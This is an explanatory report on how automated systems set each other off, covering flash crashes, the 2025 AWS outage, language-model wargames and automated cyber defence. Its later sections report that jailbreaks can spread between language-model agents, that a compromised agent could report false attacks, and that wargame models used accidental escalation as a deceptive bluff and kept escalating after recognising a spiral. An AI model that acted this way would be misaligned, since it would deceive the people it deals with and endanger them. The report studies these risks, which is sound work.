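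The model has *N* traders who watch the last *m* price movements, recorded as ups and downs, and choose among 2^(*m*+1) strategies. Very fast programs have no time to consider a long history, so their *m* is small. If *m* is 3, there are only 16 strategies, and 1,000 traders would average more than 60 to a strategy. Traders with the same strategy buy or sell at the same moment. When there are enough strategies that few traders share one, their decisions largely cancel out and typical price movements grow in proportion to √*N*. When many traders share each strategy, price movements grow in proportion to *N*. A hundredfold increase in traders would make price movements ten times as large in the first case and a hundred times as large in the second.

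In this model, the programs form a feedback loop because each one's trades change the prices that all the others watch. But the price records do not show who traded or why, so Johnson and colleagues inferred the mechanism from how long the events lasted and how their sizes were distributed. Other researchers have found simpler explanations.

Golub and colleagues blame sudden crashes and rises in share prices on a US rule that generally protects the best price on each exchange. Under this rule, an order has to take the best prices available elsewhere before it trades at a worse one. An intermarket sweep order lets a trader trade through worse and worse prices on one exchange while sending orders for the best-priced shares to the other exchanges at the same moment. About 68 percent of 5,140 sudden crashes and rises in four turbulent months began with such orders. On 7 October 2008, for example,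 shares in Goldman Sachs fell 1.6 percent in less than 400 milliseconds over 58 trades, the last 57 of which were all marked as sweep orders.

Johnson and colleagues had doubted that regulation was responsible, because a faulty rule about falling prices would not produce as many sudden rises as falls. Their argument does not rule out sweep orders as a cause, since these can be orders to buy or to sell.

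Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2017), in *Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes*, examined 5,529 events in the shares of large US companies in 2007 and 2008. A single order moved the best available price by at least 0.5 percent in about 60 percent of them, and by enough to meet the 0.8 percent threshold in more than 40 percent. A person or a program could have sent such an order, and either way the jump did not require programs to react to each other. The study's main weakness is that its data recorded times only to the nearest second.

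More precise data for 100 heavily traded shares led to a similar conclusion. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) counted 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. Of the latter, 444 were in American Airlines shares on a single day, 28 January, during a short squeeze, when investors who have bet against a share rush to buy it back. Even without these, the number nearly doubled. The gap between the best buying and selling prices usually widened before an event, and most events happened just after the main trading session opened or closed, when orders are scarce. Henrichs and colleagues therefore think that brief shortages of orders explain many of the events better than rapid reactions between traders, though they lacked the complete order books needed to exclude other causes.

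The 18,520 events are abrupt price changes, and nobody knows how many came from feedback loops. Golub and colleagues could not classify 28 percent of the events they studied, and in about 40 percent of those that Braun and colleagues studied, no single order moved the price by half a percent. Programs reacting to each other may have caused some of these events, but price records alone cannot show which.

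## The Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025

The programs that traded with each other in 2010 belonged to competing firms. On the night of 19 October 2025, copies of a single Amazon program, all doing the same job, interfered with each other and erased the internet address of one of the company's databases. The resulting disruption lasted more than 14 hours.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), which DW describes as the world's largest cloud provider, sells computing power, storage and other services to companies, governments and individuals. It runs data centres in 38 regions, and the outage happened in the largest, in northern Virginia. AWS has a policy of publishing accounts of its major failures, and released its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) within three days. Craig Howard, an engineer on the database team, gave more detail in a conference talk that December,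 which Kazuya transcribed in *AWS re:Invent 2025*.

### Why a cloud service keeps changing its addresses

Computers on the internet find each other by numerical addresses. The domain name system (DNS) translates names into these addresses, and an address record lists the addresses for a name. A program that gets no address cannot connect, even if the servers behind the name are working.

The database, DynamoDB, stores data for AWS's customers and for many of AWS's other services. In each region, hundreds of load balancers each distribute incoming requests among hundreds of servers. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* explains that at this scale load balancers easily become overloaded or underused, so AWS has to keep adding and removing them. Hardware also fails, and traffic shifts from one data centre to another. Each change alters some of the hundreds of thousands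 of address records that a service like DynamoDB maintains, too many for people to edit by hand.

AWS therefore automated the job with two programs. The Planner monitors the load balancers and regularly writes a plan of how much traffic each should get. The Enactor applies the plan by changing the records in Route 53, Amazon's DNS service.

AWS ran three copies of the Enactor in separate groups of data centres, so that updates would continue if one copy failed. Before changing a record, a copy had to take a lock, which blocked the other copies until it had finished. If the lock was already taken, the copy waited and tried again. Other AWS teams keep such locks in DynamoDB, but the DynamoDB team needed a system that would work when DynamoDB was down, so it stored the locks in Route 53.

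### How two copies left an empty record

DynamoDB has several names in each region, for different kinds of connection. An Enactor checked once that a plan was newer than the one in use, then applied it to the names one after another.

Shortly before 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, one copy failed to get a lock several times in a row. Howard called this very unusual, because such failures normally fall about evenly on all three copies. While the slow copy waited, the Planner kept writing new plans. The rest happened quickly:

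1. A faster copy applied a much newer plan to all the names. It then started a cleanup, which deletes plans far older than the one just applied.
2. At the same time, the slow copy finally got its lock and applied its old plan to DynamoDB's main name, replacing the newer one. Its check of the plan's age was out of date by then.
3. The cleanup deleted the old plan, although it was now in use, and every address for the main name disappeared with it.

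From then on, anyone who looked up DynamoDB's main name in the region received a valid reply with no addresses in it.

The Enactors were still running and receiving new plans, which would normally have closed the gap quickly, but every update failed, whichever copy attempted it. Each update also had to save a pointer to the plan it was replacing, so that staff could return to that plan if the new one was bad. Route 53 would apply the new plan and the pointer together or not at all. Because the plan in use no longer existed, the pointer had nothing to refer to, and the Enactor's code could not handle that case.

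In Surfing Complexity's *AWS re:Invent talk on their Oct 25 incident* (2025), Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures, lists five mechanisms that contributed to the outage: the extra Enactors, the locks, the cleanup, the all-or-nothing updates and the saved pointer. AWS had added all five to make the system more reliable or easier to understand. The precise coding error is less clear. Computer Enhance's *DynamoDB Don't Leave Me Hanging* criticizes Howard's talk, which lasted almost an hour, for spending twelve seconds on it.

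This was a one-way reaction, not a feedback loop. The slow copy would have applied its old plan whether or not a cleanup was running, and the deletion happened once. The copies had affected each other earlier, since a copy has to wait only if another holds the lock. But a blocked copy responded by backing off, the opposite of escalating, and the resulting delay is why its plan was so old.

### Restoring the address by hand

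The staff on duty first investigated the wrong problem. *How AWS deals with a major outage* (Gergely, 2025) draws on the account of Gavin McCullagh, an Amazon engineer who worked on the repair. An unrelated network fault had begun in the same minute as the outage, and an automatic diagnosis identified it as the likely cause. The team concentrated on the network until 12:26 a.m., when somebody noticed that the database had a separate and larger problem. Outsiders could also confuse the two problems. ThousandEyes, a network monitoring service, detected lost data packets in Virginia at about 11:49 p.m. and described them as the first visible symptom of the outage.

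Meanwhile, the DynamoDB team had received hundreds of alarms. One pointed directly to the cause, but the team took about 15 minutes to find it among the rest. By 12:38 a.m., AWS knew that the problem was in the address records.

Repairing the records was slow because nobody had needed to overwrite them by hand before, and most of the team's tools relied on the Enactor. Engineers first forced the correct addresses into Amazon's internal network, which restored some of the company's own services by 1:15 a.m. To repair the public record, they had to stop the automation so it would not interfere, delete the broken entry and create one that pointed to a backup plan. They had restored all the records by 2:25 a.m. Customers reconnected over the next 15 minutes, as the empty replies stored on other computers expired.

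The Register, a technology news site, said the repair was slow because experienced staff had left Amazon. Gergely rejects this explanation because many of the Enactor's original developers still work there and five of them joined the call that night. The evidence comes from an Amazon employee, but it is specific and fits the other difficulties Howard described.

### Recovery overloaded other systems

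DynamoDB's address had been missing for two hours and 37 minutes. The disruption continued for almost 12 more hours because other automated systems could not handle the database's return.

One of the systems that depended on DynamoDB managed the physical servers on which AWS runs its customers' virtual machines. It held a lease on each server, a time-limited claim that it had to renew every few minutes using DynamoDB. During the outage these leases gradually ran out. Virtual machines that were already running continued, but AWS could not start new ones on a server without a lease. When DynamoDB came back, the system tried to renew the leases across the region. There were so many that attempts timed out before it could complete them, and each timed-out attempt added another to the queue.

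This was a true feedback loop, since the long queue made attempts expire and the expired attempts made the queue longer. AWS has not published the figures, but an invented example shows the effect. Suppose 100,000 servers each request a lease, the system handles 1,000 requests a minute, and a request expires after ten minutes. In the first ten minutes, 10,000 servers get their leases. The other 90,000 requests then expire, and 90,000 new ones join the queue behind them. If the system has to process the expired requests first, that takes 90 minutes, and by then the new ones have expired too. The system stays fully busy but grants no more leases. If it accepted only 9,000 requests at a time, it would finish each batch in nine minutes and serve all the remaining servers in 90 minutes.

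AWS had no procedure for this situation. At 4:14 a.m., after several other attempts, engineers began limiting incoming requests and restarting the management machines. The restarts emptied the machines' queues, and by 5:28 a.m. every server had a lease.

The backlog then moved to the system that sends network settings to new virtual machines. That system fell behind from 6:21 a.m., so new machines started but could not communicate properly. Engineers reduced its load, and it caught up by 10:36 a.m.

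These delays caused false failures in a third system, the health checks for the load balancers that AWS provides to its customers. The checks test machines regularly and remove any that fail. They were now testing new machines whose network settings had not arrived, so working machines failed one check, passed the next, and went in and out of service. This switching overloaded the checking system and delayed its checks, which triggered another automatic response that took working capacity out of service in whole groups of data centres. AWS does not say in its account whether those removals added to the load on the checks, which would have made this a loop as well.

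AWS noticed the problem at 6:52 a.m. At 9:36 a.m. engineers switched off the automatic removals, the healthy machines returned to service and the connection errors stopped. They switched the removals back on at 2:09 p.m. Even a cyber defence that only isolates suspicious machines on its own network could remove healthy ones in much the same way if its detector were fooled.

An earlier outage had also required stopping a system to save it. In 2010 an automated system at Facebook made an invalid change to a configuration file, and the company had to shut down and restart the whole site, according to the slides *Cloud Outages Fast and Slow*.

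### Duration and extent

By AWS's times, the event lasted 14 hours and 32 minutes, from 11:48 p.m. to 2:20 p.m. Goodin's *A single point of failure triggered the Amazon outage affecting millions* gives exactly an hour more, which looks like an arithmetic error. The end time depends on the service, though, and operators were still repairing some customers' data warehouses at 4:05 a.m. the next day.

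The failure affected 142 AWS services, according to McGraw Hill's *When Amazon's Computers Crashed, Much of the Internet Went With It* (2025). Students could not hand in work on the teaching platform Canvas, and people could not send money through Venmo. Ookla's Downdetector site, which collects complaints about outages, received more than 17 million reports concerning 3,500 organisations. Ookla ranked the outage as the most disruptive of the year, according to TechRadar's *Downtime caused historic issues in 2025* (2025). Reports are a rough measure, since one person can file several and most people file none.

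CyberCube's risk analysts estimated that the outage disrupted about 70,000 organisations and caused insured losses of between $38 million and $581 million (Risk & Insurance, *AWS Outage Loss Estimates Range from $38M to $581M*, 2025). That range is wide, but insurers could bear even the upper figure. A wider cause of the disruption, according to The Conversation (2025), is that companies outsource their hosting and DNS to the same few providers.

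The outage also affected customers outside Virginia. In every region, users of AWS's data warehouse who logged in with a certain kind of account could not run queries for about an hour and a half, because the software looked up their permissions in Virginia. AWS's support site switched to another region as planned, but then locked out legitimate customers because the system that checks accounts returned wrong information. The site's designers had prepared for that system to stop responding, but not for it to return wrong information.

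### One owner and one goal

Programs can interact harmfully even when their goals do not conflict. The Enactors were interchangeable, with one owner and one task, whereas the booksellers' programs served two businesses with different interests. A government that ran several copies of one defensive program could have the same trouble with no foreign program involved, which would also harm any other organisations that relied on the network.

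The Enactor was also well tested by ordinary standards. It was about three years old and had passed its unit tests, which check small parts of a program separately. Howard pointed out that such a test could run a million times without producing the order of events that caused the outage. A stronger method is formal modelling, in which engineers describe a system mathematically and a computer checks every state the system can reach. AWS had such models for other parts of DynamoDB but not for this one. The team built one after the outage and found that the original design was correct and that later changes to the code had introduced the flaw, so a model made at the start would not have caught it.

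Speed also contributed to the outage. Most of the new plans came from changes in capacity or traffic that could have waited for hours. Howard said the flaw would never have been exposed if there had been fewer plans.

The repair was much easier because the programs had a single owner. Amazon could bring the Enactor's developers into one call, read the logs of all three copies and stop any program it chose. Even so, the logs were hard to interpret. The company's AI assistant, Amazon Q, helped to line them up afterwards, but the first failure it identified came more than a minute after the record had vanished, so that failure was an effect of the deletion, not its cause.

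The outage involved no adversary and nothing resembling an exchange of attacks. No copy of the Enactor was designed to stop another, or to retaliate if its own work was lost. The queue of lease requests did reinforce its own growth, but the requests all came from one company's machines, which needed the leases. The outage therefore provides very little evidence about how two hostile programs would behave.

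### What Amazon switched off and changed

The same flaw could have caused a failure in any region at any time, so AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactor worldwide, finishing at 5:38 a.m. on 20 October. This was safe because the existing addresses kept working without them. AWS could not easily add capacity while they were off, but it normally does so weeks or months before the capacity is needed. Engineers had a tested fix by 22 October, installed it in one region on 24 October and had the automation running again everywhere by 28 October.

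AWS also said it would limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail, slow incoming work in the network-settings system as its queue grows, and add new tests of how the lease system recovers. In the longer term, the DynamoDB team is splitting the database into separate units, each with its own name and program for managing addresses, so that a single bad update cannot take down a whole region.

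In Surfing Complexity's *Quick thoughts on the recent AWS outage* (2025), Hochstein notes that the limit on load balancers adds more automation, which may prevent this kind of failure but allow a rarer one. Hochstein does not call the limit a mistake, but wants companies to invest as much in manual switches, like the one engineers used at 9:36 a.m., and in people who know when to use them.

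## Language-model agents that react to one another

Most of the programs in the earlier cases followed fixed rules, and none could tell that an exchange had got out of hand. A language-model agent works from a description of its situation, so it might recognise that it and another agent are driving each other on, and stop. But it might also produce reasons to continue that no programmer would have written into a rule. Such agents do not always stop, since the pricing agent matched a simple program's rising price until it reached the highest price the researchers allowed.

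### How agents might set each other off

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) describes several ways in which agents that behave acceptably alone can cause harm together. One is the feedback loop, and the paper's examples include GovSim, a test in which language models share a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. When one agent starts to take too much, others often take more, and the resource runs out sooner. Even the most advanced of 15 models kept the resource from collapsing only 54 percent of the time.

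Whether a loop grows can depend on its starting input. Hammond and colleagues mention a 2023 demonstration that connected GPT-4V, which can describe pictures, and DALL-E 3, which draws them. The outputs stayed stable for some starting inputs and not for others. Testing two agents together from a single starting input would therefore not establish that they are safe.

Commitments to retaliate automatically are also dangerous. A threat of retaliation is most credible if nobody can call it off, which gives states a reason to leave the decision to a machine. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to guarantee a nuclear launch even if its leaders were incapacitated. A system that nobody can call off could also retaliate after a false alarm. People who can intervene do not always do so. In 2003, during the Iraq war, the operators of an American missile defence system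 had one minute to override it. They trusted the system, and it shot down a British plane, killing both people aboard.

Agents can also fail because they follow different conventions, even when each convention is sensible. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 to move right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and another to move left, as in India. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. Cyber defences could have a similar problem if one state's system routinely probed foreign networks and another's treated every probe as preparation for an attack.

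*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) focuses more on deliberate attacks on groups of agents. Older programs exchange data in fixed formats, but language-model agents often communicate in free text, which can contain instructions. A jailbreak, a message that gets a model to ignore its restrictions, can therefore spread from agent to agent. Schroeder de Witt argues that nobody can predict such cascades by analysing agents one at a time. The paper's examples of agents that already interact include cyber defence systems that coordinate their responses. In such a system, one compromised agent could report an attack that never happened, and the others might respond as if it were real.

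Both papers mainly describe what could happen. Hammond and colleagues also suggest that agents might have some advantages over people. Agents might take in more information and judge their own uncertainty better, which would prevent some of the errors that make human conflicts worse. An agent facing a copy of itself might also hold back, reasoning that the copy will probably make the same choice.

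### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026 and had more than 1.5 million agent accounts within days. About 17,000 people operated these accounts, nearly 90 each on average, according to Csernatoni and Pawlak. A misconfigured database exposed private messages between agents, 1.5 million authentication tokens and tens of thousands of email addresses.

Csernatoni and Pawlak treat this as a security failure and an accountability problem. The database would have been open whatever the agents wrote to each other, so this was not a runaway exchange. The episode is more relevant to identifying who started a conflict. An authentication token normally lets its holder act as the account it belongs to, so a stranger could have posted in an agent's name. And with 90 accounts per person, a single operator could have been behind what looked like a dispute among dozens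 of agents. A government trying to find out who had provoked its automated defence could face both problems.

### Simulated crises between states

Researchers have studied escalation between agents mostly in wargames. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues put agents in charge of eight invented nations. The agents could send messages, negotiate trade agreements, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons (*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, 2026). All five models tested escalated in some form, even from a neutral start, and tended to enter arms races. Peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones, and nuclear strikes were rare. The escalation followed no reliable pattern, which would make it hard to guard against.

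Those models are long out of date. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used three newer ones: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. The models acted as leaders of two nuclear-armed states in crises that ranged from a test of an alliance to a threat to a regime's survival.

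Every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Neither side saw the other's choice until both had committed. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each action a score, but the models read only descriptions of the actions, not the scores. Nuclear signalling, such as putting forces on alert, scored 125, using tactical nuclear weapons 450, threatening strategic strikes 850 and strategic nuclear war 1,000.

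At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, and 76 percent reached strategic threats. The rates for each model count both sides of the game against its copy:

| Model | Tactical use or higher | Strategic threat or higher | Strategic war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Threats seldom worked. The opponent de-escalated only 25 percent of the time after a nuclear-level action and 18 percent of the time after tactical nuclear use. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender, and no model ever chose one.

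### Agents that recognised a spiral

Payne's models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning, and some of it describes the escalation as it was happening. In the fourth turn of a game against Gemini, Claude wrote that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for a coming first strike, and it de-escalated. In a game against its own copy, Claude described "an extremely dangerous escalatory spiral" but then chose an expanded nuclear campaign. Its stated reason was that backing down would show every rival that pressure works.

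In the second game, a language-model agent correctly identified the spiral but still continued it, giving reputation as a reason. A program following a fixed rule could not have identified the spiral or produced such an argument.

The games also included accidents. A nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 percent chance of being carried out one to three steps higher than the model had chosen, and only the side that took the action knew the increase was unintended. That side could have tried to explain the mistake, but in several games the models used it as a bluff instead. After one accident, GPT-5.2 wrote that its opponent might now think it unpredictable, and called this a "madman" window.

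Restraint by one side did not end the exchanges. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was usually cautious, and its opponents came to predict this and took advantage of it. GPT-5.2 lost every such game against another model. In games with a deadline, opponents still predicted caution, sometimes until the turn in which GPT-5.2 launched a large nuclear attack.

### How the design of a game affects its results

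Payne's scoring rewarded escalation. Each turn, the side that had chosen the higher level gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough territorial lead won the game. To gain ground, each model had to choose a higher level than it expected from its opponent. Two players who cared only about territory would therefore form a loop with a gain above 1, whatever their temperament. Nuclear combat also destroyed both sides' forces, but a side could win before those losses affected the outcome.

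A post on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that all 46 accidents also made an action more severe. They turned two of GPT-5.2's choices, scored 725 and 950, into strategic nuclear war, which ended the games. Only Gemini chose strategic nuclear war deliberately, and only once. The 14 percent for GPT-5.2 in the table above therefore results from the accident rule, although both of its choices were already extreme.

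The post also objects to headlines about nuclear use in 95 percent of games, because even the most aggressive model chose tactical nuclear use or worse in at most 11 percent of its actions. Both figures can be right, because an average game involved about 31 choices. If each choice had an independent 11 percent chance of nuclear use, 97 percent of games would include nuclear use at least once.

Rates of escalation would differ under different rules. In *Age of LLM* (2026), a strategy game for two models, 46 of 54 matches ended in a nuclear victory and one in peace. The rules were changed partway through to make conquest with ordinary forces more competitive, and 78 percent of the matches after that change ended in a nuclear victory. The models still seldom attempted conquest, though it won in about 12 turns on average compared with 19 for nuclear victories, so the rules alone do not explain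 how often matches ended that way.

Prompts also affect how the models play. Payne's instructions described one leader as unpredictable and tolerant of risk, and told some players that their opportunity might not come again. Claude cited that phrase when it made a strategic nuclear threat. Payne replies that the models kept their distinct styles when they swapped sides. This is good evidence against the idea that the roles caused the differences between models, but the instructions could still have made all three more aggressive. Touchent (2026) notes in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* that all the games were in English, and found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese.

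Payne had no human players for comparison. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a 2024 wargame about the United States and China, and found that the models could respond more aggressively and that their responses varied with the scenario. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), a study of a simulated dispute over Greenland, compares its models' actions with a record of how states behaved in territorial disputes between 1945 and 2015. There are no historical cases of nuclear use in a crisis between great powers to compare with, and Payne suggests that people's restraint since 1945 may partly reflect luck.

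Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object that games between language models reveal how the models behave but very little about human crises. This is a strong objection to using the games to predict what presidents would do, but a weaker one here, because the question is how automated systems would behave. Their explanation for the escalation is that models learn from published strategic writing, which concentrates on threats and resolve, and from public statements in which governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. The models see much less about accepting defeat or ending a war.

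Losing any of these games, or using nuclear weapons in them, had no real consequences for the model or anyone else. Human players in a wargame also face no real consequences, but they bring professional experience and habits of caution from outside the game.

Some wargames also use a language model as the referee. Matlin (2026) warns in *Position* that model output then determines both what a player attempts and what happens as a result, so the referee itself can escalate the conflict. Payne avoided this by calculating the results with fixed formulas.

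### Interaction or disposition

A model may escalate because its opponent does, or because it tends to escalate in that kind of situation. Holding the opponent's behaviour fixed would separate the two. One of Payne's scenarios, a test of an alliance, comes close to this because GPT-5.2 hardly escalated in it:

| Players | Highest level | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and Gemini | 850 | 16 |
| Claude and GPT-5.2 | 575 | 19 |
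| GPT-5.2 and its copy | 125 | 40 |

GPT-5.2 never went above 250 in this scenario, so Claude must have made the move scored at 575. Claude escalated that far although GPT-5.2 did not follow, which points more to Claude's disposition, or its response to the scoring, than to a feedback loop between the models. Gemini's replies may have helped push the other game to 850, but Claude's median peak across its games was also around 850. Each row describes a single game, so chance could account for some of the difference.

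The games between copies also seem to reflect disposition. Two copies of Claude reached the nuclear level by turn 4 and finished by turn 7. Two copies of Gemini reached it in the first turn. The idea that copies would hold back finds support only in GPT-5.2, which was cautious against everyone when there was no deadline. (The reasoning behind that idea also requires an agent to know that it faces a copy.)

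A model's disposition can change with the situation. GPT-5.2's median peak rose from 175 in open-ended scenarios to 900 in those with a deadline, though these were different scenarios, so features other than the deadline may have contributed. Hammond and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which agents could cooperate with or exploit each other over many generations. Claude was the most cooperative of three models, at 80 to 90 percent, but in Payne's games a later Claude used tactical nuclear weapons more often than its rivals.

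*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest measurements of models' dispositions, though it tests them without an opponent. It gave eight models 151 written scenarios in many variants and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent of answers. Three models did so more often when the prompt included sentences that stressed a threat to the state's survival and raised the possibility of a nuclear strike. When asked the same question five times, the models gave the same answer every time for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. Two such agents could therefore escalate in one encounter and not in the next, even under identical conditions.

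Payne's clearest evidence of interaction is that opponents exploited GPT-5.2's caution by basing their moves on what it had done before. Models also rarely de-escalated after nuclear moves, which may be further evidence. But this would show that nuclear moves provoke escalation only if the same models de-escalated more often after milder moves.

Comparing the two studies gives a rough idea of how much the models' dispositions can explain. No model in the benchmark chose actual nuclear use in more than 1.9 percent of its answers. At that rate, 31 independent choices would lead to nuclear use in about 45 percent of games, less than half the share Payne observed. Interaction may account for some of the difference, but so may the scoring, the accidents, the deadlines and the different versions of the models. League and Dawson (2026) answer "We Don't Know" to the question in their title, *Where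 Does AI Escalation Come From?*, after running another game between two AI-played nuclear powers.

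## Whether two states' automated cyber defences could set each other off

The language models in those wargames picked their moves from a list, and every move reached the opponent. Retaliating against another state is harder for an automated cyber defence, which has to detect an intrusion, trace its source and break into the computers responsible. If it fails at any of these steps, the exchange stops.

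### The scenario of 2015

Velez-Green's essay for Defense One describes how two states' automated defences might provoke each other. Country A breaks into Country B's networks to steal information. B's defence traces the intrusion and attacks A's computers without waiting for a person, and A's defence attacks back. As the attacks multiply, they cross an automatic red line, a preset limit beyond which a defence extends its retaliation to new networks. The conflict could also spread without a red line, because attacks disable some networks and others come online to continue the retaliation.

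Velez-Green thought that people who stepped in early would still struggle to end the exchange. They would face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by carrying on, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both stopped. If B called off its counterattacks first, A could exploit the pause. But this is true only if the counterattacks protect B. If B can block A's attacks at the edge of its network, it loses little by ending its counterattacks and can do so without trusting A.

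For the exchange to continue without people, several things have to be true of each side:

1. Its defence detects the other side's action.
2. It traces that action to computers belonging to the other side.
3. It has pre-delegated authority, meaning permission given in advance, to act outside its own network.
4. It has a means of attack ready that works on those computers.
5. The other side's defence detects the attack.

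The loop breaks if any step fails on either side. A state whose automated responses all stay inside its own network therefore cannot be part of such a loop, however aggressive its rival is. The rival could still attack, but the rival's automated defence would have no counterattack to react to.

### What one intrusion could lead to

Invented numbers show how sensitive the outcome is. Suppose each side detects half of the other's actions and answers each detection with 1.5 actions on average. Every step then multiplies activity by 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75. Counting the first intrusion, the total is

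1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.75) = 4

so one intrusion leads to about four actions in all. A round trip consists of two steps, which makes the gain about 0.56. If each side instead answers every detection with three actions, a step multiplies activity by 1.5 and a round trip by 2.25. After ten round trips, activity is about 3,300 times what it was at the start. Blocking an intruder inside one's own network adds nothing to either total.

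Tracing actions to their source and hitting the right computers would usually be harder than this. If a defence detects half of the other side's actions, can trace half of those, and has a working attack for one target in five, it answers 5 percent of the other side's actions. It would have to launch more than 20 actions in each response for the exchange to grow.

Chance matters too. In the version with three answers, half of all first intrusions go undetected and lead to nothing. Others prompt three answers that all fizzle out in turn. If *q* is the probability that an exchange started by one action dies out, then

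*q* = 0.5 + 0.5*q*³

If each detection is independent of the others, the solution is about 0.62, so more than three in five intrusions would come to nothing even though the gain is well above 1. Two states could therefore have several harmless incidents and wrongly conclude that their defences were safe together.

Even a gain below 1 can cause harm. In the first version, a false alarm triggers 1.5 actions, each of which starts a chain of about four, so six actions follow with no real attack. Weaver and Ellis gave a rate of just over one false alarm a day for worm detectors. At that rate, one side's detector would cause at least six hostile actions a day between two states at peace.

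Ten round trips would take 20 minutes if each response took a minute, and about 20 hours if a person spent an hour approving each response.

### What states have automated so far

In August 2014 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, told the magazine Wired about an agency project called MonsterMind. The software would look for signs of a foreign cyberattack in internet traffic and block the attack, as other programs had done for decades, but it would also "automatically fire back, with no human involvement" (Wired, quoted in Schneier, *New Snowden Interview in Wired*, 2014). This is very close to what Velez-Green imagined a year later. However, The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program* describes MonsterMind as a plan, and Reuters' *Cyber war program 'MonsterMind' could ignite accidental conflicts, warns Edward Snowden*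 (2014) calls it a program still in development.

Snowden worried about retaliation against the wrong country, since attackers can route their traffic through computers in other countries. Such a mistake could start a loop between B and a bystander, rather than continue one between A and B, if the bystander's defence also hit back.

Hacking back was not US policy when Velez-Green wrote, but the position has been less clear since the US cyber strategy of March 2026. In that strategy, the administration promised to adopt "agentic AI in ways that securely scale network defense and disruption" (quoted in Just Security). It also promised AI tools to "detect, divert, and deceive threat actors", according to Cyber Daily. The White House (2026) wrote that it would use its full range of defensive and offensive cyber operations and give companies incentives to identify and disrupt adversaries' networks.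 Responses need not stay in cyberspace, according to TechRadar's *American power will finally stand up in cyberspace*.

None of those passages settles whether a person has to approve each disruption. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy* (2026) notes that the promised action plan did not appear with the strategy, and that it was unclear whether the administration would seek new powers for offensive operations. It compares the incentives for companies to the long debate in Congress about hacking back. Open questions include who would approve targets and who would be liable for mistakes. If companies joined in, an opponent's defence might have trouble telling a company's action from the government's.

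The US Army has gone further in practice. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026) describes a task force that Army Cyber Command set up in April 2026. The task force has designed AI agents for every role on a cyber protection team, a unit that defends military networks. The agents first practise in a sandbox, a closed test environment, and then work on the Army's own network while people check what they do. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, said in October that none of the agents had yet strayed.

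Eubank also said that all the agents' work was "human-in-the-loop" for now (Ceder, 2026, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*). A board within the command decides which tasks an agent may later do unsupervised. Each team of agents checks in with its human team daily. A daily check would be far too slow to interrupt a fast exchange, since an exchange with one response a minute would reach 1,440 responses in a day. It may be enough for agents that only analyse and protect the Army's own machines.

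Another Army project, ECHOTRIBBLE, is meant for use on other people's networks. For *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*, Biddle (2026) obtained documents the Army had sent to possible contractors. They describe agents that find their own way through computer networks and "neutralize" targets. Biddle reports that the Army, answering contractors' questions, said the project was "primarily focused" on offensive missions and that neutralising a threat could mean disabling or deleting it.

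Public records support much of this. Stanciuc (2026) found a requirement that the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight", including on air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection (*US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE*). Operators might be unable to reach an agent inside such a network. In one example from the Army's slides, the software lands on a laptop, finds other devices nearby and makes copies of itself for an iPad, an Apple desktop and a Windows PC. That would make it a worm, with the same risks as Welchia.

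ECHOTRIBBLE was still a plan in October 2026. The Army picked one of 65 proposals on 8 October, with a contract to follow. The slides scheduled a prototype for about 23 November, roughly six months after the start of work. Six months from the selection would be April 2027, so the November date looks optimistic unless work began well before the contract.

Less is public about other countries. The British defence ministry funds research on autonomous cyber defence because it cannot expand its human defences enough to keep up with attacks, according to Frazer-Nash's *ARCD newsletter Feb 2025* (2025). The campaign that Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group used AI agents against about thirty targets, but it was an espionage operation that people started, not a defence reacting to an intrusion.

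In Las Vegas in 2016, the US military research agency DARPA held the final of a contest in which automated systems found and patched flaws in their own software while exploiting flaws in their rivals'. Dotterrer and colleagues point out that these systems could handle only the file formats and kinds of flaw that the organisers had chosen, so their methods did not transfer to ordinary networks.

| System | What it does or would do | Status |
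|---|---|---|
| DARPA contest systems | Patch their own software and exploit rivals' | Tested in 2016 |
| MonsterMind | Block foreign attacks and fire back | Reported as planned in 2014 |
| Army Cyber Command's agents | Analyse and defend the Army's network | In use, with human checks |
| Project Griffin, a group of defensive agents | Defend the Army's network | Army choosing companies in October 2026 |
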